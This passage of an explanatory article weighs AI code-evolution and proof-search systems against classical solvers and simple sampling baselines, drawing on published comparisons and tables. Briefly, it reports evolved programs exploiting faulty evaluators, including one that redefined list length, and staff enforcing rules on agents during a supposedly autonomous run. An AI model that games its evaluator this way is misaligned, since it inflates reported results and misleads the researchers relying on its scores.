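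On the Dionis problem, the hybrid that came first on autoresearch had a worse median than quasi-random points. Brunzema and colleagues suspect that it wastes its early trials, because CMA-ES runs a warm-up before the language model makes any proposals. They were testing a rival's method against their own, so someone else should repeat the comparison. Still, the gap is large enough to show that a ranking from one tuning task may not carry over to another.

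The researchers also ran Sara without the surrogate, leaving it only a command line. On the standard test functions, the agent sometimes worked out the function from its scores, even though the researchers had renamed the settings and moved the optimum, and then used what it remembered. On random functions with 12 and 16 settings, which no model could have seen in training, Sara did clearly better with the surrogate. Some of the agents without the surrogate wrote their own Bayesian optimisation loop in Python, so an ablation that removes the optimiser from a capable agent may not remove classical optimisation from the search.

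Sara's program works only with a fixed list of settings. It can't yet handle code edits as candidates, so it doesn't answer the question that autoresearch left open.

### Giving AlphaEvolve's problems to a solver

Code evolution can also arrive at a classical method. Berthold and colleagues point out that when OpenEvolve searched for packings of 26 circles, it converged on a program that calls a standard local optimiser from SciPy, a free Python library. The natural baseline is to give the problem directly to an optimiser, without searching for a program.

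Berthold and colleagues did this with two global solvers, the commercial Xpress and the open-source SCIP. A global solver looks for good solutions, for instance by running local optimisation from many random starting points, and calculates a bound, a value that no solution can beat. It finds the bound by replacing the problem with an easier one whose optimum is at least as good. The solver then splits the search space into regions, calculates a bound for each and discards any region whose bound is worse than the best solution so far. If the best solution equals the overall bound, the solver has proved that the solution is optimal.

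Besides circle packing, they took two more geometry problems from AlphaEvolve's list. One asks for an arrangement of n points that makes the ratio of the largest to the smallest distance as small as possible. Scaling the whole arrangement doesn't change this ratio, so the smallest squared distance can be set to 1. That leaves a short problem: minimise t such that every pair of points i and j satisfies

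1 ≤ |xᵢ − xⱼ|² ≤ t

For 16 points in the plane, this has 33 unknowns and 120 pairs.

The other problem is to pack n hexagons of side 1 into the smallest possible hexagon, and here the formulas take some expertise. A hexagon is the set of points that satisfy six inequalities aₖx + bₖy ≥ cₖ, one for each side. Two hexagons give twelve inequalities, and the hexagons don't overlap exactly when there are weights λ₁, …, λ₁₂, none negative and adding up to 1, such that

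Σλₖaₖ = 0, Σλₖbₖ = 0 and Σλₖcₖ ≥ 0

If some point lay strictly inside both hexagons, it would satisfy all twelve inequalities strictly, and adding them up with the weights would give 0 > Σλₖcₖ, which contradicts the last condition. The solver chooses the weights along with the positions and rotations. For 11 hexagons there are 55 pairs, and so 660 weights.

| Problem (lower is better) | AlphaEvolve | Solvers | Improvement |
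|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance ratio, 16 points in the plane | 12.88927 | 12.88924 | 0.0002% |
| Squared distance ratio, 14 points in space | 4.16585 | 4.16578 | 0.002% |
| Side of the outer hexagon, 11 hexagons | 3.93010 | 3.92485 | 0.13% |
| Side of the outer hexagon, 12 hexagons | 3.94192 | 3.94165 | 0.007% |

The gains on the distance problem are so small that the solvers may only have reproduced AlphaEvolve's arrangements more precisely. The gain for 11 hexagons is much larger. Berthold and colleagues suggest that solvers do relatively better on problems with many constraints, but acknowledge that this rests on only a few examples.

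Berthold and colleagues describe the solving times as seconds or minutes, but the runs in their follow-up paper were longer. A typical run had 5,000 seconds of random starts and then up to 10,000 seconds of global search, on one processor core. Their best results used five such configurations, or up to about 21 hours in total. For packing circles into an ellipse, a simple run found the best known solution within a minute. For the other problems, the follow-up gives the time a solver took to get within 1%, 5% or 10% of the best known value. Getting within 1% took about 3 seconds for circles in a square and 18 minutes for polygons. AlphaEvolve improved the 26-circle record by only about 0.07%, so the time to get within 1% doesn't show how long a solver needs to set a record there. Nobody can compare these times with the computation AlphaEvolve used, because, as *EvoX* (2026) notes, its number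 of iterations is not public.

A solver's results also depend on how the problem is formulated. In the follow-up, Berthold and colleagues tested five versions of their polygon model on 750 packing problems. Their standard version includes a mathematically redundant constraint that requires the centres of any two polygons to be at least a certain distance apart. The solvers found a packing for 734 of the problems with this constraint and for only 416 without it. Another reasonable-looking addition, which rules out mirror images and renumbered copies of the same packing, made the result worse on 539 problems. A less experienced team using the same software could easily have produced a much weaker baseline and concluded that solvers can't do this.

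All five authors have an interest in solvers looking good. Two work for FICO, which sells Xpress, and three work at Zuse Institute Berlin, which develops SCIP, as they disclose in the follow-up. This hardly affects the packings, because anyone can check them, and both solvers found the improved packing for 32 circles. But it may have affected which problems they chose. They report on three kinds of problem from a list of more than 50, and all three have short formulas. They say the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal balls can touch a central one, suits solvers less well because the number of pairs grows too quickly.

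The interest is more visible in FICO's own article, which presents proof as the fundamental difference between the two approaches. According to the article, AlphaEvolve finds good solutions, while optimisation "proves optimality" or at least gives a bound. On these problems the bounds were loose. The bound for 32 circles is 8.6% above the best packing, and the typical gap for polygons is 10% to 15%. For six or more polygons, the solvers generally couldn't improve on the bound that comes from adding up the areas. FICO's packing of 26 circles wasn't optimal, since Packomania now lists a better one. So on these problems the solvers were mostly doing what AlphaEvolve does, finding good solutions without proving they are the best.

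### What makes a classical baseline strong

People who build AI systems often don't know which classical method is best for a given problem, and research on partial differential equations shows how much that can matter. These equations describe how quantities such as pressure and velocity change over space and time, and engineers solve them numerically to simulate air, water and plasma. Since about 2016, researchers have trained neural networks to produce approximate solutions faster. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, looked for every article that used machine learning to solve such an equation from fluid mechanics or a related field and that compared its speed with a standard numerical method. Of the 82 articles they found, 76 claimed to beat the standard method, and 60 of those 76 (79%) had used a weak baseline.

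They judged each comparison by two rules:

- **Equal accuracy or equal runtime.** A numerical method calculates on a grid, and a coarser grid makes it faster and less accurate. Many articles timed a fairly inaccurate network against the very accurate fine-grid simulation that had produced its training data. By that standard, a numerical method could be orders of magnitude faster than itself.
- **An efficient method for that particular equation.** The best method can be orders of magnitude faster than a merely adequate one, and which method is best depends on the equation.

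McGreivy and Hakim then re-ran ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines. Four of them show how far the results moved.

| Problem | Original baseline | Stronger baseline | Network's speed, as published | Network's speed, re-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional fluid flow | Spectral method, 64 × 64 grid | Discontinuous Galerkin method, 7 × 7 grid | 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
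| Two-dimensional fluid flow | Finite-volume method | Spectral method | 80 times faster | Slightly slower |
| One-dimensional advection | Finite differences, 100 cells | Discontinuous Galerkin method, 13 cells | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Two-dimensional Poisson equation | Iterative solvers | Direct solver (LU decomposition) | 12 times faster | 35 to 500 times slower |

The discontinuous Galerkin method fits a small polynomial inside each grid cell, so it can reach the same accuracy with far fewer cells. The stronger baseline beat the network in seven of the ten re-runs.

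The 79% depends on two reviewers' judgement, but they passed an article whenever they were unsure. The seven out of ten result is less general, because McGreivy and Hakim mostly chose highly cited articles on one- and two-dimensional problems with simple shapes. Classical methods for these problems have had decades of work, and networks may do better on messier ones. McGreivy and Hakim also noticed that articles with strong baselines tended to report smaller improvements, so a very large speed-up is a reason to check the baseline.

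Both rules carry over to AI agents with little change. The agent and the optimiser should have the same budget or be compared at the same score, and the optimiser should be one that specialists would choose for that problem. When the choice is unclear, McGreivy and Hakim advise asking a specialist and stating that the choice is uncertain.

They also caution that general-purpose software gives up speed to work on many problems, so beating it with a specialised network is not much of an achievement. This makes the solver results on AlphaEvolve's problems more impressive, because there general-purpose software beat programs that AlphaEvolve had evolved for each problem.

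McGreivy and Hakim also recommend reporting how many times someone has to use a new method before it repays the cost of making it. Suppose generating the data and training the network take a total time C, the classical method takes time t per solution, and the network is s times as fast. The network breaks even after N solutions, where

N = C / (t(1 − 1/s))

If C is 100 hours, t is one minute and the network is 10 times faster, N is about 6,700. For an algorithm that an agent has discovered, C is the time the search took. If a search took 100 hours and made a one-minute job 1% faster, the job would have to run about 600,000 times to save as much time as the search used.

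## What would the same language model have found with a simpler method?

When an agent writes whole programs, the language model inside it can serve as a baseline if it is run with a simpler method. This baseline keeps the model, the task description and the evaluator, and simplifies only the program that chooses the model's next prompt. Classical optimisers can't replace such an agent because they need formulas or a fixed list of settings.

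### How code evolution works

In each round of code evolution, a language model edits one earlier program, the parent, after reading a few others as inspirations. AlphaEvolve's code is not public, but *CodeEvolve* describes a similar open system in detail. The search may start from one trivial program, such as a function that returns zero, which the model uses to write several separate first attempts. The system picks each parent with probability proportional to 1 divided by the program's rank, so out of ten programs it picks the best 34% of the time and the worst 3%. It also gives the model two or three inspirations and a few of the parent's ancestors. A program that crashes scores zero.

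Without safeguards, an evolutionary search can fill up with programs descended from one early high scorer. To counter this, CodeEvolve splits its population into islands that evolve separately and only occasionally copy good programs to a neighbouring island. It also keeps an archive of the best program of each type, such as the best in each range of running times. In at least a fifth of its steps, it explores by picking a parent program at random and having a language model rewrite the prompt. That share can rise to half when scores stop improving.

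ShinkaEvolve also uses islands and inspirations, and it divides the work between several language models of different prices. It has tens of settings.

All this machinery is based on the assumptions that a model writes better programs after reading earlier ones, and that high-scoring programs are the most useful ones to show it. Showing the model earlier programs makes the prompts longer, which costs money, and slows the search, because each step has to wait for earlier results.

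### Independent and sequential sampling

Gideoni and colleagues test the assumptions with two baselines. Independent sampling asks the model for many separate answers, without showing it earlier programs, and keeps the best one. It has no settings of its own. Sequential sampling starts with a batch of 20 programs, picks three at random from those that ran without errors, regardless of score, and adds them and their scores to the prompt for the next batch of 20. After ten batches it starts over from scratch. Each method fits in one Python file.

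Building on earlier programs should help when a good answer needs several separate improvements. Suppose it needs three, and each has a one-in-ten chance of appearing in a given program. Independent sampling must get all three at once, which takes roughly 1,000 programs on average. A search that keeps each improvement as it appears needs about 30. If the answer needs only one improvement, both methods take about 10. However, the search can keep an improvement only if it raises the score. A circle-packing program that runs its own numerical optimiser may also make hundreds of small improvements in a single trial, even under independent sampling.

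Independent sampling also makes it cheap to estimate how reliable the method is. If c of n sampled programs match a target score, a smaller search that draws k of them finds at least one with probability

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If 4 of 2,000 programs match the target, a search of 200 has a 34% chance of success and a search of 1,000 has a 94% chance. Estimating the same thing for a code-evolution system means running the whole system many times.

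### Nine mathematical bounds at $20 each

Gideoni and colleagues took nine problems from the AlphaEvolve paper and gave ShinkaEvolve and both baselines $20 of model calls per problem. All three methods used Google's Gemini 2.5 models and the same prompts, which contained very little expert advice. Some of the problems ask for the best constant in an inequality. The Heilbronn problem asks for 11 points in a triangle, placed so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible.

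| Problem | Best before AlphaEvolve | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.5098 | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.8892 | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower) | 0.3523 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
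| Erdős minimum overlap (lower) | 0.3809 | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher) | 1.14465 | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Distance ratio, 16 points (lower) | 12.890 | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn triangles (higher) | 0.036 | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions (higher) | 592 | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
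| Packing 26 circles (higher) | 2.634 | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Sequential sampling did about as well as ShinkaEvolve on the nine problems, beating it on four, tying on two and losing on three. Independent sampling did somewhat worse than ShinkaEvolve, with two wins, two ties and five losses. Both baselines were faster, taking one to three hours per problem, while ShinkaEvolve took about ten.

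The comparison looks competently run. One of its three authors works at Sakana AI, which built ShinkaEvolve, and ShinkaEvolve's lead developer helped with the runs. The team also adjusted ShinkaEvolve's settings because the defaults were not competitive with the baselines.

However, using only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem weakens the comparison. Only one of ShinkaEvolve's three low-advice runs on circle packing reached the published score, so sequential sampling lost that problem to a result that ShinkaEvolve may not usually get. The counts also changed between versions of the work. An earlier workshop paper by Gideoni, Tang and colleagues, *Random Baselines for Simple Code Problems are Competitive with Code Evolution*, reported that independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of nine problems, compared with four in the later paper.

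The results are less informative about AlphaEvolve. It improved the previous record on all nine problems, while sequential sampling and ShinkaEvolve each did so on four and independent sampling on two. AlphaEvolve's success on all nine is partly due to the choice of problems, since it beat the best known result on only about 20% of its full list. It probably also had a much larger budget and more expert advice. The simple methods competed with another search that also had a $20 budget, and nobody has run them at AlphaEvolve's budget.

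On the kissing number problem, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 balls, while both baselines reached only 438, far below the 592 that mathematicians already had. Gideoni and colleagues note that models tend to build an arrangement from scratch instead of extending a known one. More samples would not help much if the model almost never starts from the known arrangement. But ShinkaEvolve did even worse, with 402, so the problem doesn't favour code evolution over sampling. AlphaEvolve's lead could come from its budget, its starting point or its search method, and the published results aren't enough to tell which.

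### Kaggle competitions and optimisation contests

The same team then tried two kinds of task where the score is less like a formula. One was machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle, which the code-evolution agent AIDE was designed for. Each method had 24 hours and one GPU for each of ten past competitions.

Sequential sampling beat AIDE in six of the ten competitions, and independent sampling beat it in two. A fair coin would come up heads at least six times in ten about 38% of the time, so sequential sampling and AIDE effectively tied. Each earned five medals by Kaggle's standards, but all five of sequential sampling's were silver or better, against three of AIDE's. Independent sampling did clearly worse, beating the median human entrant in four competitions, against eight for each of the others.

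Even the baselines needed some feedback in these competitions. First drafts almost never ran, because the data had quirks that the competitions' descriptions didn't mention, so Gideoni and colleagues let the model debug each program until it worked.

The other test used ten problems from ALE-Bench, a benchmark in which AI systems write heuristics for hard optimisation problems. With 50 programs per problem, independent and sequential sampling each beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of the ten. This result is harder to attribute to chance, since a fair coin would land heads at least eight times in ten only about 5% of the time. Gideoni and colleagues suggest that small edits use up the limited number of programs, or that a strictly step-by-step search gets stuck on a poor early idea. If either explanation is right, ShinkaEvolve should recover with more programs. ShinkaEvolve also ran with only Gemini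 models, though it normally mixes in others.

### Proof search at hundreds of dollars per problem

The best evidence at larger budgets comes from formal proofs in Lean, a language whose compiler checks every step of a proof. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) report in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* that Google DeepMind ran an elaborate agent, AlphaProof Nexus, on 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and solved nine, at a few hundred dollars each.

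The full agent keeps a shared database of unfinished proofs. A checked proof is either right or wrong, so partial progress has no natural score. The team therefore had a cheaper model compare unfinished proofs and turned the results into ratings like those used in chess. The full agent can also call AlphaProof, a system trained to prove statements in Lean. The basic agent has none of these features and consists of a language model that edits a proof, reads Lean's error messages, and writes notes for its next attempt.

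The team returned to the nine solved problems and ran both agents on them. The full agent made 10 attempts per problem, each with 10 copies of the prover, while the basic agent made 100 separate attempts with one copy each. The basic agent solved all nine. The full agent was two to five times cheaper on problems 125 and 138, but cost about twice as much on the others.

The comparison favours the full agent because the nine problems were ones it had already solved, which excluded any that only the basic agent could solve. This makes the basic agent's success more impressive, and the team had no motive to make its own elaborate system look unnecessary. The team says that simple loops had done poorly on competition problems when it planned the project, and that models have improved since. The model matters a great deal, as the basic agent solved none of the nine with two smaller Gemini models.

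Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026), in *h1*, tested another simple loop against AlphaProof Nexus with the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. On five of the Erdős problems, one long attempt with h1 succeeded 82.5% of the time at an average of $121, compared with 76% at $317 for the full AlphaProof Nexus. These averages leave out problem 125, where all sixteen h1 attempts failed. Counting it would lower h1's success rate to about 69%, possibly below AlphaProof Nexus's. The dollar figures also cover only successful attempts, which understates the cost of any method that often fails. With failures included, h1's average rises to $138.

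A larger comparison supports the same conclusion but is less well matched. In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) gave language models a command line, a text editor and a tool that reports the remaining budget, then ran them on 492 conjectures about integer sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 of them, while AlphaProof Nexus had settled 44 at a similar cost of roughly $10 per solved conjecture. But Opus 4.8 came out about three months after the model inside AlphaProof Nexus. DeepMind's team also checked its 44 results by hand for conjectures mistranslated into Lean, which can be much easier to settle, and Adamczewski did not. In a cleaner test on a subset of 100 conjectures, Adamczewski gave the same models helper agents, lasting memory and a to-do list, and found that these made no difference.

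These simple loops return Lean's errors to the model, so they are not independent sampling. Their results are good evidence that shared databases and ratings aren't needed, but they don't show that a model can succeed without feedback.

### Repairing a failed program or writing a new one

Researchers in program synthesis, where models write code to pass a set of tests, had already studied how much feedback helps. In self-repair, a model reads the error message from its own failed program, explains the mistake and writes a corrected version. Early studies found that this raised success rates, but some did not account for the extra model calls it requires.

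Suppose a new program passes with probability p, and a repair of a failed program passes with probability r. After one failure, the next call can either repair that program or write a new one. At least one of two new programs passes with probability 1 − (1 − p)², and one program plus one repair succeeds with probability p + (1 − p)r. Repair is better only when r is greater than p. If p is 0.3 and r is 0.2, the chance of success is 44% with a repair and 51% with a second new program.

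Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, compared self-repair with independent sampling, using equal numbers of programs. On APPS, a set of programming-contest and interview problems, GPT-4 did best when it wrote many first drafts. With 10 drafts and one repair of each, its pass rate was 1.05 times that of 20 independent samples. With 2 drafts and 10 repairs of each, it was 0.97 times that of 22 samples. GPT-4's largest gain from self-repair was 8%. Counting tokens (the units of text that models read and write) instead of programs gave the same overall pattern.

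The model's explanations of its own mistakes were the weak point in self-repair. When human programmers wrote the explanations for GPT-4, the share of repairs that passed rose from 33.3% to 52.6%. Feedback from a stronger model also helped weaker models beat independent sampling at every budget.

Later results fit this account. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) compared up to five rounds of self-repair with five independent samples on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. Repair matched or beat sampling for three of four models and did worse for the smallest, which has 8 billion parameters. Repair used 11% to 54% fewer tokens. The two methods used different amounts of randomness, so feedback may not explain the whole difference. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) found that, at the same budget, small models did better when they started again without seeing the failed program than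 when they tried to repair it.

*Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) separates feedback into the failing code, the evidence from running it, and a bare instruction to try again. The bare instruction acts like a placebo in a drug trial because it uses a model call without adding information. But beating the placebo isn't enough to justify repair. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* found no clear advantage for feedback over generic placebos once it added fresh attempts to the comparison.

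How much feedback helps depends on whether the model can use it. The models in the 2026 proof searches are far stronger than GPT-4 was in 2023, and Lean's error messages identify the exact step that failed, so it makes sense that feedback loops did well there.

### Comparisons by the builders of evolutionary systems

Simple baselines are still rare. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) cites an audit of 27 self-improving systems for recommendation and ranking, none of which ran a random search with an equal budget.

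*CodeEvolve* compares its system with ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve on nine problem instances, using the same model, the same number of evaluations and three runs each. CodeEvolve had the best average on six. On the 26-circle problem it averaged 2.63576, against 2.54962 for OpenEvolve and 2.47568 for ShinkaEvolve. The design is sound, but the other two systems ran with CodeEvolve's configuration and only minor changes. Gideoni and colleagues found that ShinkaEvolve needed tuning before it was competitive.

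CodeEvolve also tests a "no evolution" version, which repeats the first prompt and never shows the model its other programs. This is close to independent sampling. The full system beat this version on average on most of the problems, and was the only version to beat AlphaEvolve on the 32-circle problem.

That seems to contradict Gideoni and colleagues, but the conditions were different. CodeEvolve used Qwen3-Coder-30B, a much smaller model than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and gave each program 60 seconds instead of five minutes. A weaker model with less time is less likely to produce a good packing in one attempt, so a search that builds on earlier programs has more room to help. The comparison also counts evaluations rather than money, and calls that include earlier programs cost more.

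Evolution beat repeated prompting more clearly in *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026), where the task was to write programs that divide a mobile network's capacity among services. Every method got 64 proposals from Claude Haiku 4.5 and was run ten times. Repeated prompting improved little after the first few proposals, while all the evolutionary versions kept improving.

Results also depend on how many separate searches are run. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) tested three evolutionary methods on five tasks, varying the number and length of the searches. On one task, the method that looked worst with a single search was the best with forty. Comparing methods at only one setting can therefore identify the wrong one as best, even when their budgets match.

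A faulty evaluator can also favour evolutionary search, because a program that exploits the fault scores highly and becomes a parent. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) re-ran candidate programs to check them. On one task, this eliminated a fivefold headline gain and the ranking of methods that depended on it.

### What ablation adds

CodeEvolve's "no evolution" ablation removes several parts at once. The standard approach is to remove one part at a time and attribute the difference in score to that part.

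An ablation can locate the source of a gain because it keeps the model, prompt and evaluator the same, whereas an outside baseline usually differs in many ways at once. If sequential sampling matches ShinkaEvolve, then ShinkaEvolve's extra components gave no net benefit, but one of them could still be useful if others were harmful.

Removing parts one at a time can mislead when one part can stand in for another. Moalla and colleagues gave h1 several tools for searching Lean's library and testing pieces of a proof. It solved 69 of 100 competition problems with all the tools and 49 with none. Removing any single tool lowered the total by at most four, which makes each one look nearly worthless. But adding one search tool to the version with no tools recovered most of the 20-problem gap, so the main benefit came from having some way to look things up.

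Parts can also depend on each other. When packing 32 circles, CodeEvolve beat AlphaEvolve if it showed the model other programs as inspiration, but not if it showed only a program's ancestors. Using both beat AlphaEvolve with fewer evaluations. Testing every combination of parts reveals such effects. Tsoukalas and colleagues did this for AlphaProof and evolution, comparing a basic agent with versions that added one or both. AlphaProof alone made little difference on four of six problems, while the agent with both was the best on the two hardest. Each added part doubles the number of combinations, so testing them all is impractical for most teams.

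Ablations also tend to favour the full system, because its builders chose the settings with every part in place. And they can't test whether the design was needed at all. In CodeEvolve's tests on 32 circles, the system reached AlphaEvolve's score only when it had its archive and its islands could exchange programs. But the general-purpose solvers Xpress and SCIP matched CodeEvolve's best score, 2.93957, with no language model or islands.

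Replacing a part is often more informative than deleting it. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) took a single program from the middle of an evolutionary run on a maths problem and used Bayesian optimisation to tune its numerical settings. This often matched or beat the run's final score. The language model had contributed the program's structure early on, and a classical optimiser could have done much of the later work.

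## How much of the result came from the people who set up the problem?

In the comparisons between code evolution and simple sampling, every method used the same task description and evaluator. People wrote both, so they may deserve some of the credit for a discovery, but a baseline that uses the same setup can't show how much.

People usually supply:

- the problem, which for AlphaEvolve's mathematical results came from Terence Tao and two other mathematicians, according to *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (Davis, 2025)
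- the formulation, which determines what counts as a candidate
- the evaluator
- a starting program
- hints in the prompt about what is likely to work
- edits to the program after the search ends

Setting up the problem can take a lot of work. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues (2026) followed 11 mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve for three months and created more than 2,300 experiments, about 200 each. The mathematicians rarely ran just one experiment on a problem. They often began with short runs and changed the setup before starting runs that lasted several days.

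One mathematician wanted to cut a set of edges with as few planes as possible. The number of planes alone didn't indicate whether a solution with six planes was close to working with five, so a member of the AlphaEvolve team suggested letting solutions miss some edges at a high penalty. Other users had to close loopholes in their evaluators, including one that a program had exploited by redefining what the length of a list meant. The study shows how much people did, but without a comparison group it can't show how much their work improved the scores.

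### Better hints and a better formulation

Gideoni and colleagues measured the effect of hints on ShinkaEvolve. Its standard prompt for packing 26 circles includes the best known score, a suggestion to put larger circles near the centre, and the names of SciPy optimisers that the program can use. ShinkaEvolve reached its published packing in all three runs with this prompt and in one of three with almost no advice. This is weak evidence on its own, because if hints made no difference, three of the four successes would still fall in the hinted group 20% of the time.

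The same hints made the simple methods worse. Independent sampling fell from 2.632 to 2.626 and sequential sampling from 2.6359 to 2.621. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote the hints after seeing ShinkaEvolve's mistakes, so the hints may not fit the mistakes of other methods. Simple methods can benefit from hints that suit them. In the team's earlier workshop paper, independent sampling found ShinkaEvolve's packing within 1,000 programs when the prompt included a function for calculating the largest possible radii exactly.

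Changing the formulation had a much clearer effect on the uncertainty inequality, one of the nine problems in the $20 comparison. For a function f, let A(f) be the distance from zero beyond which f is never negative, and let f̂ be its Fourier transform, which describes f as a mixture of waves. The problem is to find the largest constant C for which

A(f) × A(f̂) ≥ C

holds for every f that meets certain conditions. Any such f gives an upper limit on C, so a lower score is better. Mathematicians had searched among functions of the form

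f(x) = (α₀H₀(z) + α₁H₄(z) + α₂H₈(z) + α₃H₁₂(z)) e^(−πx²), with z = √(2π)x

where the Hₙ are standard polynomials called Hermite polynomials. These functions equal their own Fourier transforms, so the score is just A(f)². In this formulation, AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both sampling methods all moved the limit from 0.3523 to 0.3521.

Gideoni and colleagues then added four more terms, up to α₇H₂₈. The highest power in H₂₈ has a coefficient of 2²⁸, about 270 million, which makes the calculation numerically unstable, so they rescaled the polynomials. With the new formulation, ShinkaEvolve and both sampling methods reached 0.3482 on the same $20 budget. The researchers' new formulation improved the result by 0.0039, about 20 times as much as any method had by searching the old one.

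### The two-by-two design

To separate the contribution of the setup from that of the agent, researchers can run the agent and a simple method, each with a plain setup and an expert one. That gives four scores:

| | Plain setup | Expert setup |
|---|---|---|
| Simple method | S₀ | S₁ |
| Agent | A₀ | A₁ |

The expert setup adds S₁ − S₀ to the simple method's score and A₁ − A₀ to the agent's. The agent's credit is A₀ − S₀ with the plain setup and A₁ − S₁ with the expert one. The interaction is the difference between these two credits:

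interaction = (A₁ − S₁) − (A₀ − S₀)

The whole gain from the simplest combination to the best-equipped one is then

A₁ − S₀ = (S₁ − S₀) + (A₀ − S₀) + interaction

A positive interaction means the agent gains more from the expert setup than the simple method does. This extra gain requires both the agent and the expert setup, so there is no principled way to divide it between them.

Gideoni and colleagues' results provide the scores this design needs for two problems. The agent is ShinkaEvolve, the simple method is sequential sampling, and each score is the best one reported.

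| Problem | Simple, plain | Simple, expert | Agent, plain | Agent, expert | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty inequality (lower is better) | 0.3521 | 0.3482 | 0.3521 | 0.3482 | 0 |
| Packing 26 circles (higher is better) | 2.63590 | 2.621 | 2.63598 | 2.63598 | +0.015 |

On the uncertainty inequality, the entire gain came from the formulation, so the agent gets no credit for it. On circle packing, ShinkaEvolve leads the simple method by 0.00008 with the plain prompt and by 0.015 with its own developers' hints. Giving both methods those hints would look like a fair comparison, but it would make the reported lead almost 200 times as large. Each of the simple method's scores comes from a single search, so some of the 0.015 could be luck.

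Giving every method the same prompt is not enough to make a comparison fair. Gideoni and colleagues used a plain prompt throughout, which is neutral but may understate the performance of an agent that makes good use of advice. Alternatively, a person could spend the same number of hours tuning the prompt for each method.

Most announcements report only one of the four scores, the agent's with the expert setup. The invented scores below show why that isn't enough.

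| Explanation | Simple, plain | Simple, expert | Agent, plain | Agent, expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent accounts for the gain | 80 | 80 | 90 | 90 |
| The setup accounts for the gain | 80 | 90 | 80 | 90 |
| The gain needs both | 80 | 80 | 80 | 90 |
| Either one is enough | 80 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

An announced score of 90 is consistent with all four explanations. Comparing it with a simple method that uses the plain setup doesn't distinguish between them, because the gap is 10 points in every row. Giving the simple method the expert setup shows whether that setup is enough without the agent, but a score of 80 leaves open whether the agent needed it. Taking the hints away from the agent shows whether it needed them, but not whether a simple method would have done just as well with them.

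### Starting programs, edits and help along the way

Starting programs can have a large effect too. Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel (2026), in *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, found that the quality of a search's early programs predicts how well it ends. They spent part of a fixed token budget on many separate attempts, then started the main search from the best of them. This improved the results of existing systems, including ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, by 2% to 21%. The language model wrote these starting programs, and the tokens it used counted toward the budget. When a person writes a strong starting program, the token count does not include that work. Sakana AI says that when it used AI for software optimisation, people set the strategy and built a strong program for the AI to improve.

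People also decide what kind of program to ask for. Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets (2026), in *ImprovEvolve*, asked the model for three functions: one makes a starting solution, one improves a solution and one randomly disturbs it. A fixed loop alternates between disturbing and improving. They compared this with asking for one complete program, using the same evolution settings and three runs of each. For packing 11 hexagons into a larger one, the larger hexagon's average side length was 3.9309 with the complete program and 3.9261 with the three functions, a difference unlikely to arise by chance.

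Unusually, Kravatskiy and colleagues also report scores from before and after a human expert edited the evolved programs.

| Problem | Previous best | Evolved program | After human edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 hexagons (lower is better) | 3.9249 | 3.9245 | 3.9245 |
| 14 hexagons (lower) | 4.2690 | 4.2724 | 4.2690 |
| 17 hexagons (lower) | 4.614 | 4.6188 | 4.6136 |
| 23 hexagons (lower) | 5.413 | 5.4848 | 5.4000 |
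| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.96102 | 0.9512 | 0.96258 |

Without edits, the program set records for 11, 12, 15 and 16 hexagons. The claimed records for 14, 17 and 23 came only after the expert swapped in a different local optimiser, softened the penalties for overlaps and allowed more iterations. The result for 14 matches the previous best to four decimal places, so any improvement is very small. For 23 hexagons, the unedited program did worse than a packing people had already found.

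The autocorrelation record is harder to attribute because the expert both edited the program and started it from AlphaEvolve's solution, which already scored 0.96102. Running the edited program from its own starting point would separate the two effects.

Kravatskiy and colleagues also tried replacing the expert with Gemini 3 Pro, which made small edits to the hexagon program. For 11 hexagons, the edited version reached 3.9270, worse than the unedited program. The human edits didn't improve the result for 11 hexagons either, so this doesn't show that the expert was better. The team thinks that an agent able to test its own edits would do better.

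People may also step in during runs that developers call autonomous. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two coding agents that spent two weeks trying to train a small language model in fewer steps. Staff intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress, but also to enforce the rules and restart stalled agents. One agent, Claude Code, found an optimiser idea called Contra-Muon only because a restart made it look at new public submissions. Both agents later used the idea in their best recipes. In a separate run that allowed only new ideas, neither agent beat the baseline.

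### Claims that nobody needed expertise

Some developers say their systems don't need this kind of human help. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?*, a 2026 note from an organisation that evaluates AI systems, collects several such statements. Hiverge, a company whose system set a speed record for training an image classifier, wrote that "domain expertise is no longer a prerequisite for breakthrough results". METR replies that expertise can go unnoticed in the choice of problem, the model's training and the checking of solutions.

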